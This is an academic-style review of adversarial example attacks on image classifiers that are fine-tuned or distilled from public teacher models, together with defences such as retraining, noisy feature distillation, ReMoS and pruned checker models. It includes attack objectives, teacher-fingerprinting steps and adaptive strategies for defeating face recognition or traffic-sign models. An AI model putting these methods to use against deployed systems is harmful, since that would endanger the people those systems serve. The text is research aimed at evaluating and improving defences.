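Some black-box attacks never use the student, so they can succeed however different the provider makes it from the teacher. One is the query attack without a surrogate, which succeeded on 28% of images against the CIFAR-10 ResNet50. The provider could block this form of the attack, and P-RGF, by returning only labels, because both need probabilities to compute the loss. But Cheng and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses a surrogate's gradient when the server returns only labels, so an informative student could still help an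 attacker.

Attackers can also train their own surrogate, and in Hong and colleagues' test this did about two thirds as much damage as a white-box attack. This limits what unpairing can achieve against attackers with suitable data and computing power. Once the published student is a worse surrogate than one they could train, they will use their own, and further unpairing reduces the provider's accuracy without hindering them. They can also use their own model's gradient as the prior in P-RGF. Unpairing still deprives attackers who lack the data or hardware of a ready-made surrogate.

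The harder cases for the defence are attacks that start from the unpaired student and try to undo the unpairing. Suppose the student's gradient is the teacher's gradient plus an unrelated part that varies quickly from one point to the next. An attacker can add slight random noise to the image many times, compute the student's gradient each time, and average the results. The teacher's part adds up and the unrelated part tends to cancel. If s is the ratio of the unrelated part's length to the teacher's, and the unrelated parts are independent and at right angles to the teacher's gradient, averaging over K points gives a cosine of about

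$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/K}}$$

A student with a cosine of 0.5 has s² = 3. Nine points would raise the cosine to about 0.87, and thirty to about 0.95. The attacker runs the student locally, so this requires no queries to the server.

The attack fails if fine-tuning has removed the student's sensitivity to the teacher's weak directions, because averaging gradients can't restore it. The attack is therefore a useful test of whether that sensitivity is gone. A provider that measures the cosine only at clean images could overestimate its protection, and should repeat the measurement with averaged gradients and at later steps of a PGD attack.

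An attacker might also undo the defence by fine-tuning. The provider changed the student in a few epochs, and an attacker could train it for a few more on ordinary images without the gradient term. Experiments would be needed to show whether this restores the student's resemblance to the teacher. The attacker at least starts with a network that already performs the task well, which is an advantage over training a surrogate from random weights.

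### Later work on published models

Research since 2022 has mostly left similarity unpairing untested. In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort defences for on-device models into obfuscation, authorisation, trusted execution and watermarking. The first three are meant to keep people from extracting or using the model, and watermarking helps an owner prove that a copy is theirs. Similarity unpairing fits none of these categories well, because it fine-tunes a model to do less harm elsewhere if it is extracted. The survey also excludes attacks on cloud models unless the attacks interact directly with the model on the device, so it largely omits the threat to the provider's server.

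*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest successor, VeilNN, which addresses a slightly different problem. When every phone runs the same model, an attacker who extracts it from one phone has white-box access to the model on all the others. VeilNN gives each user a different version, mainly to keep attacks built on one phone's version from working on other phones. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well attacks built on a phone's version work on the original model, which is the relevant test for a server running that model.

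VeilNN inserts groups of artificial neurons whose effects on the next layer cancel out, splits some layers in two, merges others, and adds pairs of layers that together leave their input unchanged. These steps disguise the architecture, but they can't reduce transfer by themselves, because two networks that compute exactly the same function have the same input gradient.

The reduction must come from the other step, which alters the weights. VeilNN breaks a layer's weight matrix into directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and adds independent noise to the strengths in each copy. Zhang and colleagues support this with a formula in which transfer falls as the cosine between two copies' singular values falls. But they assume the noise is small, and small noise barely changes the cosine. If the noise changes each singular value by at most 10%, the cosine is at least 0.98, so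 the support for VeilNN comes from its experiments rather than this formula.

Those experiments show a limited effect. At an obfuscation strength of 0.6, examples made on one phone's copy fooled other phones' copies 45.51% of the time and the original model 41.61% of the time. An attacker who had the original fooled the phones' copies 80.03% of the time, nearly twice the rate from copy to original. The gradient account allows for this difference because the two models' gradients can differ in length. Noise in the weights may also make the copies less certain of their answers and so easier to fool.

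The defence also worked better against some attacks than others. Across strengths from 0.4 to 0.6, it stopped an average of 57.71% of FGSM examples but only 43.74% of PGD examples. It stopped 45.65% of examples from Ghost, a method built for transfer that Zhang and colleagues treat as the natural adaptive attack. The average over all five attacks was 49.19%, so about half of the examples still worked. The obfuscated models lost an average of 3.29% in accuracy over the same range.

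Zhang and colleagues also compared VeilNN with retraining the model under different settings. At the smallest perturbation budget, VeilNN stopped 56.92% of adversarial examples and retraining stopped 44.29%. At the largest, the figures were 35.29% and 29.83%. The retraining result agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that separately trained networks share many weak points. VeilNN's lead suggests that deliberately changing a copy can make it less useful to an attacker than an independently trained model would be, although the lead shrinks to about 5 points at the largest budget. The comparison didn't include similarity unpairing, so it doesn't show whether random noise or a directly trained gradient term gives more protection for the same loss of accuracy.

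Giving everyone a different copy also lets an attacker combine information from several copies. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might compare models from several devices to reconstruct the original weights, and they disguise the architecture partly to prevent this. But an attacker may not need the weights. If the differences between copies are independent, averaging the copies' input gradients would bring out the part they share, just as averaging over noisy images would for a single student. By the same formula, if four copies each have a cosine of 0.5 with the original, their average would have a cosine of about 0.76. A provider that unpairs its student again for each new release could face the same problem, because an attacker can keep the old versions.

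## Retraining a student so its features differ from a public teacher's

When the teacher is public and the student is private, the attacker can use the teacher as a surrogate, and the student's owner can change only the student. Wang and colleagues devised an attack on students that copy a teacher's layers. As a defence, they proposed retraining the student until its internal features no longer match the teacher's. All their success rates are for adversarial examples made on the teacher and tested on the student.

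### The feature-matching attack

The attacker starts with a source image x_s and a target image x_t from the class that the student should wrongly report. Write T_K(x) for the values at the teacher's layer K when its input is x. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\ \|T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x_s) < P$$

where d measures how visibly x′ differs from the source and P is the perturbation budget. Everything in this problem comes from the teacher, so the attacker needs no gradients from the student.

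A perfect match at a frozen layer K would fool the student whatever its later layers do, but a near match can be enough too. Suppose the student added only a final linear layer, with weights w_A for the target class and w_B for some other class. If the student scores the target image higher for A than for B by a margin m, it still prefers A for the altered image whenever

$$\|T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\|_2 < \frac{m}{\|w_A - w_B\|_2}$$

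If the margin is 6 and the weight difference has length 2, the attack succeeds whenever the remaining distance is below 3. The attacker doesn't know the margin or the length, but can keep reducing the distance without them.

For d, Wang and colleagues used structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and is 0 when they are identical. At a budget of 0.003, they couldn't see the changes to faces. When they limited the straight-line distance instead, the attack had a similar success rate but often left tattoo-like marks. Each pair of images took about two minutes on one graphics card.

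The untargeted version needs a direction to push the image in, and the attacker doesn't know where the student's class boundaries lie. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the attacker five target images from different classes and kept the attempt whose features came closest to its target's.

### Success depends on how much the student copied

Wang and colleagues built four students. For each task they chose the number of frozen layers that gave the best clean accuracy.

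| Student (tested on) | Teacher (made on) | Layers frozen | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Iris | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic Sign | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flower | ResNet50 | none of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The four cases also differ in task, budget and sometimes architecture, so the table alone doesn't prove that copying explains the difference in attack success. A better test is to change the layer that the attacker matches. On Traffic Sign, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. It fell at deeper layers, which the student had retrained, and at shallower ones. Early layers respond to lines and edges, which an attacker can't easily imitate within a small budget. On Face, matching layer 13 or deeper gave a targeted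 success rate above 88.4%, while matching layer 10 or shallower gave at most 1.2%.

Fine-tuning every layer doesn't guarantee safety, however. Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial for the PyTorch software library to build a classifier of ants and bees. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when the student trained only its last layer and 87.4% when it trained all of them. They suspect the weights barely changed because the student trained for 25 epochs at a low learning rate. The task also has only two classes, so a targeted attack had just one boundary to cross. A student's protection seems to depend on how far its weights have moved from the teacher's, and the number of frozen layers is only a rough guide to that.

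Owners with little data can't just train more layers, because doing so can sharply reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues cut the Face training set from 90 images per person to 50, a student with 13 frozen layers reached 19.1% accuracy, compared with 97.69% for a student with 15.

### Why attacks on the teacher's output did so badly

An attacker might instead craft an image to fool the teacher's own classifier and hope that it also fools the student. Wang and colleagues tried this with a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner, and fewer than 0.3% of the examples fooled the student on any of the four tasks. They attribute this to the student having its own classification layer, and therefore different class boundaries. Transfer was far higher in the experiments of Ojha and colleagues, where the teacher and student had the same classes.

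The 0.3% may understate how well this route can work. An attack that seeks the smallest change that fools the teacher leaves little margin for fooling a second model. The Iris result suggests that the changes were tiny. Randomly dropping 2% of the pixels cut that student's accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%, so almost any sizeable change should have fooled it. Features still seem the better target, because *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* also found attacks on a surrogate's intermediate features more potent than attacks on its output layer.

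### Finding out which teacher a student came from

The attack requires the right teacher, but few good public ones exist, and an attacker can test each in turn. If a student froze everything except its last layer, its scores for an image x are

$$S(x) = W_N\,T_{N-1}(x) + B_N$$

where W_N and B_N are the weights and biases of the new layer. For each candidate teacher, the attacker makes a fingerprint image that drives T_{N−1}(x) to zero, using the same optimisation as before with a vector of zeros as the target. If the guess is right, only the biases remain. Wang and colleagues expected the biases to be nearly equal across classes, so that the student would give every class almost the same probability.

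They measured this evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure how unevenly wealth is distributed. It is 0 when all classes get the same probability and (n − 1)/n when one of n classes gets all of it. In an experiment with seven students and seven candidate teachers, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right teacher and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. Testing all seven candidates with ten fingerprint images each takes 70 queries. The method could even tell apart two releases of Google's InceptionV3, which have the same architecture but different weights.

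Wang and colleagues then tested the whole procedure on students they had built from Google's and Microsoft's tutorials, again retraining only the last layer. The fingerprints identified both teachers, and the targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% and 99.4% of the time.

The method fails if the student retrained more than its last layer, as with the Traffic Sign and Flower students, which always gave coefficients above 0.839. It also fails if the service returns only a label, because the attacker can't compute the coefficient. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2022) treats exposure of the teacher as a threat in itself, and covers both students that fine-tune the early layers and students that reuse them unchanged.

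### The neuron-distance defence

The owner starts from a finished student, unfreezes all its layers and trains it again on the same data. Write S_K(x) for the student's values at layer K, the last one it had copied. Retraining minimises the ordinary cross-entropy on the correct labels, subject to

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \big\|\,|W_s| \circ \big(T_K(x) - S_K(x)\big)\big\|_2 > D_{th}$$

The term in round brackets is the difference between the teacher's and student's features for a training image. |W_s| lists the total size of each layer-K neuron's outgoing weights, and ∘ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A difference in a neuron therefore counts for more if that neuron strongly affects the next layer. D_th is the smallest total distance the owner will accept.

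In practice, the owner turns the constraint into a penalty. With D for the sum on the left, the loss becomes

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda\,\big(\max(D_{th} - D,\ 0)\big)^2$$

where λ is large enough to enforce the threshold. The penalty vanishes once D passes D_th, and from then on the student trains only for accuracy. Similarity unpairing, by contrast, keeps pushing the gradients apart throughout training. The constraint applies only at layer K, but Wang and colleagues found that the earlier layers drifted away from the teacher's too, so an attacker gained nothing by matching a shallower one.

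Raising D_th lowers the attack's success but can also lower clean accuracy. The threshold has no natural unit, because it depends on the number of images and the scale of the features, so the owner has to raise it step by step and stop when accuracy falls too far. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for two of the students.

| Student (tested on) | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
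| Face | Clean accuracy | 98.55% | 95.69% |
| Face | Targeted success, made on VGG-Face | 92.6% | 30.87% |
| Face | Untargeted success, made on VGG-Face | 100% | 91.45% |
| Iris | Clean accuracy | 88.27% | 91.0% |
| Iris | Targeted success, made on VGG16 | 100% | 12.6% |
| Iris | Untargeted success, made on VGG16 | 100% | 94.83% |

(The Iris attack starts from 100% here rather than 95.9%, probably because the defence tests used examples from whichever layer had worked best.)

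Accuracy on Iris rose because retraining happened to find better weights. On Face, accuracy fell by 2.86 points, which raised the error rate from 1.45% to 4.31%, so the model misidentified about three times as many people. Every student needs its own retraining. For the Face student this took two hours, compared with several minutes for normal training, but that is little time for a model that stays in service for months.

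The main alternative tested leaves the student unchanged, randomly drops pixels from each incoming image, and takes a majority vote over three tries. Dropping about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks on Face to 30.3%, almost the same as retraining did, but accuracy on clean images fell to 91.4%. The method was useless on Iris because the missing pixels disrupted the student's classification as well as the attack.

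### Distance alone is not protection

The constraint compares the two models' features for the same image, but the attack depends on whether two images with similar features in the teacher also have similar features in the student. A student can therefore satisfy the constraint and remain just as easy to attack.

In many image classifiers, each neuron passes positive values on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Dividing the weights and biases feeding layer K of such a network by ten, and multiplying the weights leaving it by ten, produces a student whose features are a tenth of the teacher's but whose answers are the same for every image. The feature difference is 0.9 times the teacher's features and the outgoing weights are ten times larger, so the weighted distance is nine times what the teacher's features alone would give under the old weights. An image that matches the target at the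 teacher's layer K still matches it at the student's, so the attack works as well as before.

Targeted success fell, which would not have happened if the retrained students had simply used this shortcut. The fingerprint test supports the same conclusion. An image that zeroes the teacher's features would also zero a scaled copy of them, but the true teacher's fingerprints gave average coefficients above 0.9846 on both retrained students. With 65 classes, the highest possible value is 64/65, or about 0.9846, so the Face student assigned nearly all its probability to a single person. Retraining had rearranged the features, although the constraint did not require it to. An owner who uses this defence should therefore run the attack against the retrained student and not rely on the distance reached.

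### Why untargeted attacks survive

On Face, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 64 possible answers and a targeted attack with only one.

Suppose a student has only two features and picks the class with the nearest centre. The source class is centred at (0, 0), the target at (10, 0) and a third class at (4, 6). In the original student, the attack moves the source image to (9, 0), which is nearest the target. The retrained student maps the same attacked image to (4.5, 3), which is 5.4 from the source, 6.3 from the target and 3.0 from the third class. The targeted attack therefore fails, but the student still misclassifies the image, as the third class.

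The constraint does not limit how far a small change to an image can move the student's own features. *Headless Horseman* (2020) shows that an attacker can exploit this without any information about the victim's classes. Its attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 by over 40%.

The 94.83% attack success rate remaining on Iris is weak evidence of any remaining resemblance to the teacher. Before the defence, untargeted attacks on the Iris student succeeded almost every time, whichever layer the attacker matched, because the student misread almost any noisy image. General sensitivity to noise is a less likely explanation for the 91.45% on Face, where the original student remained 91.4% accurate with about 40% of the pixels missing. The retrained Face student is probably still vulnerable to changes in some of the same directions as the teacher. Attacking it with images made on an unrelated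 teacher would help settle this, as a similar control did for distilled students in Ojha and colleagues' experiments.

Untargeted attacks still succeed, and how much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Unlocking another person's account by face requires a targeted attack, but an untargeted one is enough for someone who wants to avoid being recognised or to make a car misread a stop sign.

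### The claim that attackers have no countermeasure

Wang and colleagues state that the defence has no clear countermeasure. The attacker lacks the student's training data and so can't repeat the retraining to obtain the same student. In their conference slides, they argue that changes to the student should be unpredictable, which would leave the attacker nothing to adapt to.

The claim hardly matters for untargeted attacks, since the unmodified attack still works more than nine times in ten. For targeted attacks, the tests used an attacker who optimised against the teacher as if the student had never changed. The 30.87% is therefore a result against a non-adaptive attack, and an adaptive one might succeed more often.

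The simplest way to improve the attack is to make several attempts. Wang and colleagues drew their source and target images at random, and note that an attacker could do better by picking a source that already resembles the target. The attacker could also use several photographs of the target person. If each attempt had an independent 30.87% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 84% of the time. On Iris, where the rate is 12.6% per attempt, the figure would be 49%. Both figures are probably too high, because attempts on the same person are unlikely to be independent, but the attacker could test the attempts with a handful of queries. With more queries, the attacker could use the teacher's features as a transfer prior. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* found that its transfer attacks worked well as priors when the attacker could make a small number of queries.

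The attacker can also prepare for a student they have never seen. They could collect images for a similar task, train several students from the same teacher, apply the defence to each, and look for one altered image that matches the target in all of them:

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big\|S_K^{(j)}(x') - S_K^{(j)}(x_t)\big\|_2$$

These stand-ins would differ from the real student but share its starting point and objective, so an image that fools many of them might well fool the student too. Wang and colleagues accept similar reasoning elsewhere, saying that an attacker could get round the dropped pixels by dropping pixels while making the image, and might get round a group of students with different teachers by summing the distances for all of them. Their only reason why this reasoning shouldn't also apply to a retrained student is that the attacker lacks its training data. That makes the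 attack harder, particularly for an unusual task, but matters less when the student recognises celebrities or traffic signs, since anyone can find pictures of those.

Hiding the teacher's identity adds limited protection, because an attacker can make an adversarial example on each of the few candidate teachers and send them all. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Defending Against Misclassification Attacks in Transfer Learning* that a different defence outperformed earlier ones against both targeted and untargeted attacks.

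### Feature distancing

A later method trains directly on the relation that the attack exploits. Ji, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against attacks tailored to transfer learning via feature distancing*, make feature-matching examples on the teacher and then use them to train the student. Their triplet loss compares three images at a time, here the altered image, its source and its target. In its usual form, with S for the student's features and μ for a chosen margin, it is

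$$L = \max\big(0,\ \|S(x') - S(x_s)\|_2^2 - \|S(x') - S(x_t)\|_2^2 + \mu\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the altered image is closer to its source than to its target by at least the margin μ. If the student only shrank its features tenfold, both distances would shrink, but the altered image would still be closer to the target, so the loss would stay above μ.

Pulling the image back towards its source should also help against untargeted attacks, which the neuron-distance constraint did not address, but this depends on the margin. In the two-feature example, the altered image at (4.5, 3) has squared distances of 29.25 from the source and 39.25 from the target. The triplet loss is therefore zero for any margin up to 10, even though the student still picks the third class. The owner needs to use a larger margin or add an ordinary classification loss on the altered images.

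Ji and colleagues tested the method on three transfer-learning tasks under a range of attack settings. They report that it was the only method they evaluated that had both high robust accuracy and high clean accuracy on every task. Robust accuracy is a stricter measure than targeted success because an image misclassified as something other than the attacker's target still counts against the student. Wang and colleagues' retrained Face student would have a robust accuracy of about 9% at best under the untargeted attack.

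The training examples depend only on the teacher, which never changes, so the owner can make them once and reuse them in every epoch. Adversarially robust distillation cannot reuse examples this way, because it must attack the current student at each step. Even so, at two minutes per pair, making one example for each of the 5,850 images in the Face training set would take 195 hours on one graphics card, so an owner would want a faster version of the attack.

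Reusing adversarial examples made on the teacher also limits what the student learns to resist. An attacker who matches features across several stand-in students would produce images the real student never trained on. A fair test of feature distancing would give the attacker stand-ins trained the same way as the student.

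## Distilling a public teacher's features into a freshly initialised student

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2021; first posted in 2020) starts with a randomly initialised student and trains its features to match the teacher's. The neuron-distance defence instead gives the student its teacher's weights and then pushes its features away from the teacher's. The teacher is again public and the student private. Unless stated otherwise, success rates below are for adversarial examples made on the teacher and tested on the student.

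Shahbaz Rezaei and Xin Liu designed an attack on students whose owners had retrained only the last layer. Chin and colleagues began with this attack and found that it also fools students whose owners fine-tuned every layer.

### An attack that needs only the teacher

The feature-matching attack requires an image of the class the attacker wants the student to predict. Rezaei and Liu's attack, from *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, needs no such image and instead exploits how a final linear layer adds up its inputs.

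Let F_i(x) be the teacher's i-th feature just before that layer, and W_{c,i} the student's weight from that feature to class c. If an image makes F_i very large and leaves the other features at zero, the score for class c is roughly W_{c,i}F_i. The class with the largest weight then has the highest score, and its margin over the other classes grows with F_i. For two classes with weights of 0.06 and 0.05, the scores differ by 0.5 when F_i is 50, and softmax gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.62. Raising F_i to 1,000 increases the difference to 10 and the probability to more than 0.9999.

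To find such an image, the attacker minimises

$$L = \gamma\,\big(F_i(x) - 1000\big)^2 + \beta \sum_{l \neq i} \max\big(F_l(x),\,0\big)^2$$

where γ and β set the balance between the two terms. The second term ignores negative values because the network turns them into zeros anyway. The student's weights appear nowhere in this loss. The attacker doesn't know which class a given feature will trigger, so they make one image per feature and try them in turn. The same images work against any student built on that teacher.

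Rezaei and Liu tested the attack on students made by retraining only the last layer of VGG-Face. When the student had five people to recognise, 87.82% of the images were classified as one of them with at least 99% confidence, and it took an average of 48 images to trigger all five. With twenty people, 79.16% of the images reached that confidence, and it took an average of 413 to trigger all twenty. Photographs of random strangers reached it 12.60% of the time. ZOO, a query attack that doesn't use the teacher, succeeded 76.12% of the time and needed about a million queries to the student.

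These images had no perturbation budget, and most started from a blank picture. The experiment therefore shows that a stranger could get past a face login, but it doesn't show that imperceptible changes to a photograph would work. Later tests on image classifiers start from photographs in the student's own task and limit how much they can be changed.

### Why fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place

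Rezaei and Liu had already tried retraining more layers of the face student. The attack became weaker but still worked, and the student lost accuracy because it had so few images to learn from.

In a broader test, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, fine-tuned a ResNet18 and a ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet, for each of five tasks: recognising indoor scenes, birds, flowers, human actions and dog breeds. The attack succeeded more than half the time in eight of the ten cases, with an overall rate of 58.01%. When they divided each of a fine-tuned student's weights by the teacher's original value, most of the ratios were close to 1. Fine-tuning on a small dataset changes most weights very little, so the student remains a near copy of its teacher, like the ants-and-bees classifier of Wang and colleagues.

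Students that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch had the lowest attack success of any method in the comparison, but on average they reached only 58% of the fine-tuned students' accuracy. At that ratio, if a fine-tuned student had 80% accuracy on some task, a student trained from scratch would have about 46%. Few owners would accept that loss in exchange for protection.

### Noisy feature distillation

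Chin and colleagues' method, noisy feature distillation, tries to recover the accuracy without bringing back the teacher's weights. The owner creates a student with random weights and freezes the teacher. Each training image then goes through both networks. In its common form, with S_l and T_l for the student's and teacher's features at layer l, a feature-matching loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + \lambda \sum_{l} \big\|S_l(x) - T_l(x)\big\|_2^2$$

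The first term trains the student on the correct labels. The second, with weight λ, trains it to reproduce the teacher's features. These features give the student thousands of numbers per image in addition to the single label, which partly makes up for the shortage of images.

A student can inherit weaknesses through its teacher's features even if it never had the teacher's weights. Ojha and colleagues' Hint students, which also matched an intermediate layer, were easier to fool with the teacher's adversarial examples than independent students were.

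The noise is meant to limit this. It comes from dropout inside the student, which sets a random share p of a layer's values to zero at each training step and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. Its effect on feature matching is easy to work out for a single linear unit. Let the unit receive values h_j through weights w_j, and let t be the teacher's value that it should reproduce. Averaged over the random choices, the squared error becomes

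$$\Big(\sum_j w_j h_j - t\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p} \sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2$$

The first part is the ordinary matching error. The second is a penalty for relying heavily on any one input. Suppose the target is 10 and every input equals 1. A unit that uses a single input with a weight of 10 has a penalty of 100 times p/(1 − p), while a unit that uses ten inputs with weights of 1 has a penalty of only 10 times p/(1 − p). Both match the teacher perfectly, but the second has a lower total loss, so training pushes the student towards it.

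An attacker who raises one input by 5 shifts the first unit's output by 50 and the second's by 5. A student trained this way can keep features that many of its neurons support together, and should be less likely to copy responses that depend on only a few. But an attacker who can raise all ten inputs by 5 still shifts the second unit's output by 50. The argument also covers only a single linear unit, so it makes the method plausible but doesn't prove that noise lowers transfer in a deep network.

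The remaining addition to distillation is stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from many points in training to produce the final model. If the weights fluctuate independently around a good solution, averaging n sets of them divides the variance by n. Zhang and colleagues describe these additions as heuristic tricks for recovering accuracy.

### Accuracy and resistance

Chin and colleagues report clean accuracy competitive with fine-tuning. A later retest by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable, and it included enough variants to separate the effects of the starting weights from those of feature matching. Among these variants, DELTA is ordinary fine-tuning with feature matching added, and DELTA-R is feature matching from random weights without the noise.

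| Student | Starting weights | Matches teacher's features | Dropout and weight averaging | Clean accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Teacher's | No | No | Baseline |
| DELTA | Teacher's | Yes | No | Above baseline in some cases |
| Trained from scratch | Random | No | No | 58% of baseline on average |
| DELTA-R | Random | Yes | No | Between scratch and baseline |
| Renofeation | Random | Yes | Yes | Between scratch and baseline |

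Feature matching made the student easier to attack when the student started from the teacher's weights. Attacks fooled DELTA's students more often than plainly fine-tuned ones, succeeding over 75% of the time on ResNet18. This fits the pattern in Ojha and colleagues' results. When the student started from random weights, feature matching recovered part of the lost accuracy. Zhang and colleagues judge Renofeation effective at reducing inherited weaknesses, but criticise its accuracy and complicated configuration.

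The retest may understate how accurate Renofeation can be, because it gave every method the same 30,000 training iterations. Zhang and colleagues found that students trained from scratch converged much more slowly than fine-tuned ones, so an equal number of iterations probably favours fine-tuning. Both random-start methods also did worse on ResNet50 than on ResNet18, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training a more complex network on a small dataset. A short training run would make that difficulty worse. The retest is still relevant to an owner who can train a student only for as long as fine-tuning takes.

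Zhang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of malicious images that the student misclassifies. Students trained from scratch had 58% of the baseline accuracy, so they must misclassify at least 42% of clean images on average, and by this definition they would have a high success rate even if the attack did nothing. Yet their rate was the lowest, at about a quarter of the rate for fine-tuned students, a level that the best alternative matched. The count therefore almost certainly excludes images that the student already got wrong. That makes the comparison fair, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer can get one from an inaccurate student without any effort.

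### What the extra training costs

A student that starts from random weights is likely to need more training steps than a fine-tuned one. Each step also takes more computation, because the teacher has to process the image too. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a forward pass through a teacher of the same size would add about a third to each step. If the student needed, say, three times as many steps, training it would take around four times as much computation as fine-tuning.

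Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned students reached their best accuracy within 50 minutes on the indoor scenes and within 100 minutes on the birds. Four times that would be roughly three to seven hours for a single task. The extra training time matters more to a company that builds many students or retrains them often. The finished student is no slower to use, since it uses the teacher and the noise only during training.

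### Keeping only part of the teacher

Zhang and colleagues proposed ReMoS, which keeps some of the teacher's weights instead of discarding them all. It runs the student's training images through the teacher and counts how often each neuron is active. A weight gets a high score if it is small and the neurons at its two ends are often active on the student's task. Small weights score higher because large ones carry more of the teacher's knowledge, including its weaknesses. ReMoS keeps the high-scoring weights, sets the others to zero, and fine-tunes the result as usual.

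ReMoS cut the attack's success rate to about 25% of its rate against the fine-tuned student on ResNet18 and 22% on ResNet50, while accuracy fell by less than 2%. The extra work took minutes. Part of this success may be because ReMoS mostly resets weights in the deeper layers, and the attack targets the last features before the classifier. But ReMoS also removed 63% of the inherited failures under attacks that target neurons throughout the network.

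In *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose the weights more directly. Their tool, SeaM, learns which weights to keep by gradient descent on a loss that combines the student's classification error with the share of weights it retains. After fine-tuning, its students inherited 57% fewer defects on average than students that reused the whole teacher. Qi and colleagues compared SeaM with fine-tuning and ReMoS but not with Renofeation, so Zhang and colleagues' retest remains the best evidence on how these approaches compare with a random start.

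ReMoS also reduced inherited adversarial failures in language models by 40%. Zhang and colleagues left Renofeation out of the language-model tests because the methods designed for images could not reach reasonable accuracy on text.

### Which attackers the tests covered

Rezaei and Liu's attack makes its image from the teacher alone. It uses the student only to check whether the image works, and it is not adjusted for how the student's owner trained it. The additional attacks in the retest were also based on the teacher. The evidence for noisy feature distillation therefore concerns attackers who neither search by querying the student nor adapt to the defence. However, Zhang and colleagues built the malicious images from the student's own dataset, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

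Against such attackers, starting the student from random weights mainly makes the public teacher a poor surrogate, but an attacker can still train a better one. Even separately trained networks share many vulnerabilities, as Hong and colleagues showed with a pair of ResNet50s. An attacker with images for the same task could go further and follow the Renofeation procedure, using the same teacher and a different random initialisation.

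The choice of attack may also make the defence look stronger than it is. On natural photographs of faces, Rezaei and Liu found that the largest feature averaged 23.86 and never exceeded 47.22, while their attack aims for 1,000. A student trained to match its teacher on natural images gets no training on features twenty times their normal maximum, so the two models could easily differ there. Such extreme values also make the attack easy to detect, since an owner could reject any image with a feature above 50. When Rezaei and Liu kept their attack within that limit, it almost never worked.

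The feature-matching attack of Wang and colleagues would be a harder test. It targets the features of a real image, which are in the normal range and which a distilled student has learned to reproduce. It would pass the check on feature size, and it would show whether the noise has made the student differ from its teacher in the region where it was trained to match.

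## Pruned classifiers that check the student's answer

The neuron-distance defence and Renofeation change the student to defend against feature matching and other attacks made on the teacher. In *Defeating misclassification attacks against transfer learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) leave the student unchanged and add a large set of two-class models that check its answers. They published an earlier version of the defence in 2019. The teacher is again public and the student private. Unless stated otherwise, success rates are for adversarial examples made on the teacher and tested on the student, with any defence in place.

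The student first classifies the image as usual. If it predicts class A, the defence randomly picks five of the two-class models that separate A from another class. If all five also predict A, the defence returns A. Otherwise, it rejects the image.

Wu and colleagues make each "distilled differentiator" by pruning a copy of the teacher and retraining it on labelled images of two classes. Despite the name, this isn't knowledge distillation, because they don't train the differentiator to match a teacher's output probabilities or features.

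### Building a differentiator

The owner first runs each class's training images through the teacher and records how active each part of the network is. Every differentiator that involves a class can reuse that class's records.

For the pair A and B, the owner removes the parts of the copied layers that are least active on those two classes. These are whole filters in convolutional layers and individual connections in fully connected layers. The owner alternates this pruning with training the other layers on images of A and B, for several rounds. The copied layers stay frozen, so the training can't repair any damage from pruning them. Even so, accuracy in the 2019 tests rose above 90% after two rounds on faces and four on traffic signs.

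A small example shows why pruning can stop the attack. Suppose a neuron at the layer the attacker matches adds the outputs of two earlier filters. A clean image of the target gives 4 and 0, and the attacker's image gives 1 and 3. Both total 4, so the later layers receive the same value for both images. If the second filter is normally inactive for both classes, the owner prunes it. The target image still gives 4, but the attacker's image now gives 1.

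For this to work, the owner has to prune layers earlier than the one the attacker matches, because deleting the same entries from two nearly identical lists of features leaves them nearly identical. An attacker could also adapt. In the example, an attacker who knew that the second filter was gone could try to raise the first filter's output to 4 instead.

Choosing how much to prune is difficult. The owner removes a set share of each layer rather than using a fixed cut-off, because typical activity levels differ too much between pairs. But the best share also differs between pairs. When Wu and colleagues pruned five differentiators by the same amounts in 2019, one kept 97% accuracy but was still fooled by 80% of attacks. Another resisted every attack but had only 50% accuracy, which is chance level for two classes.

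### Counting the models

Each pair of classes needs its own differentiator, so K classes need K(K − 1)/2 of them. For 83 faces, that is 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 differentiators. Each person appears in 82 of them, and the second phase uses five of those 82. Adding an 84th person would require 83 more differentiators, but the existing ones could stay unchanged. A service with 1,000 classes would need 499,500 differentiators.

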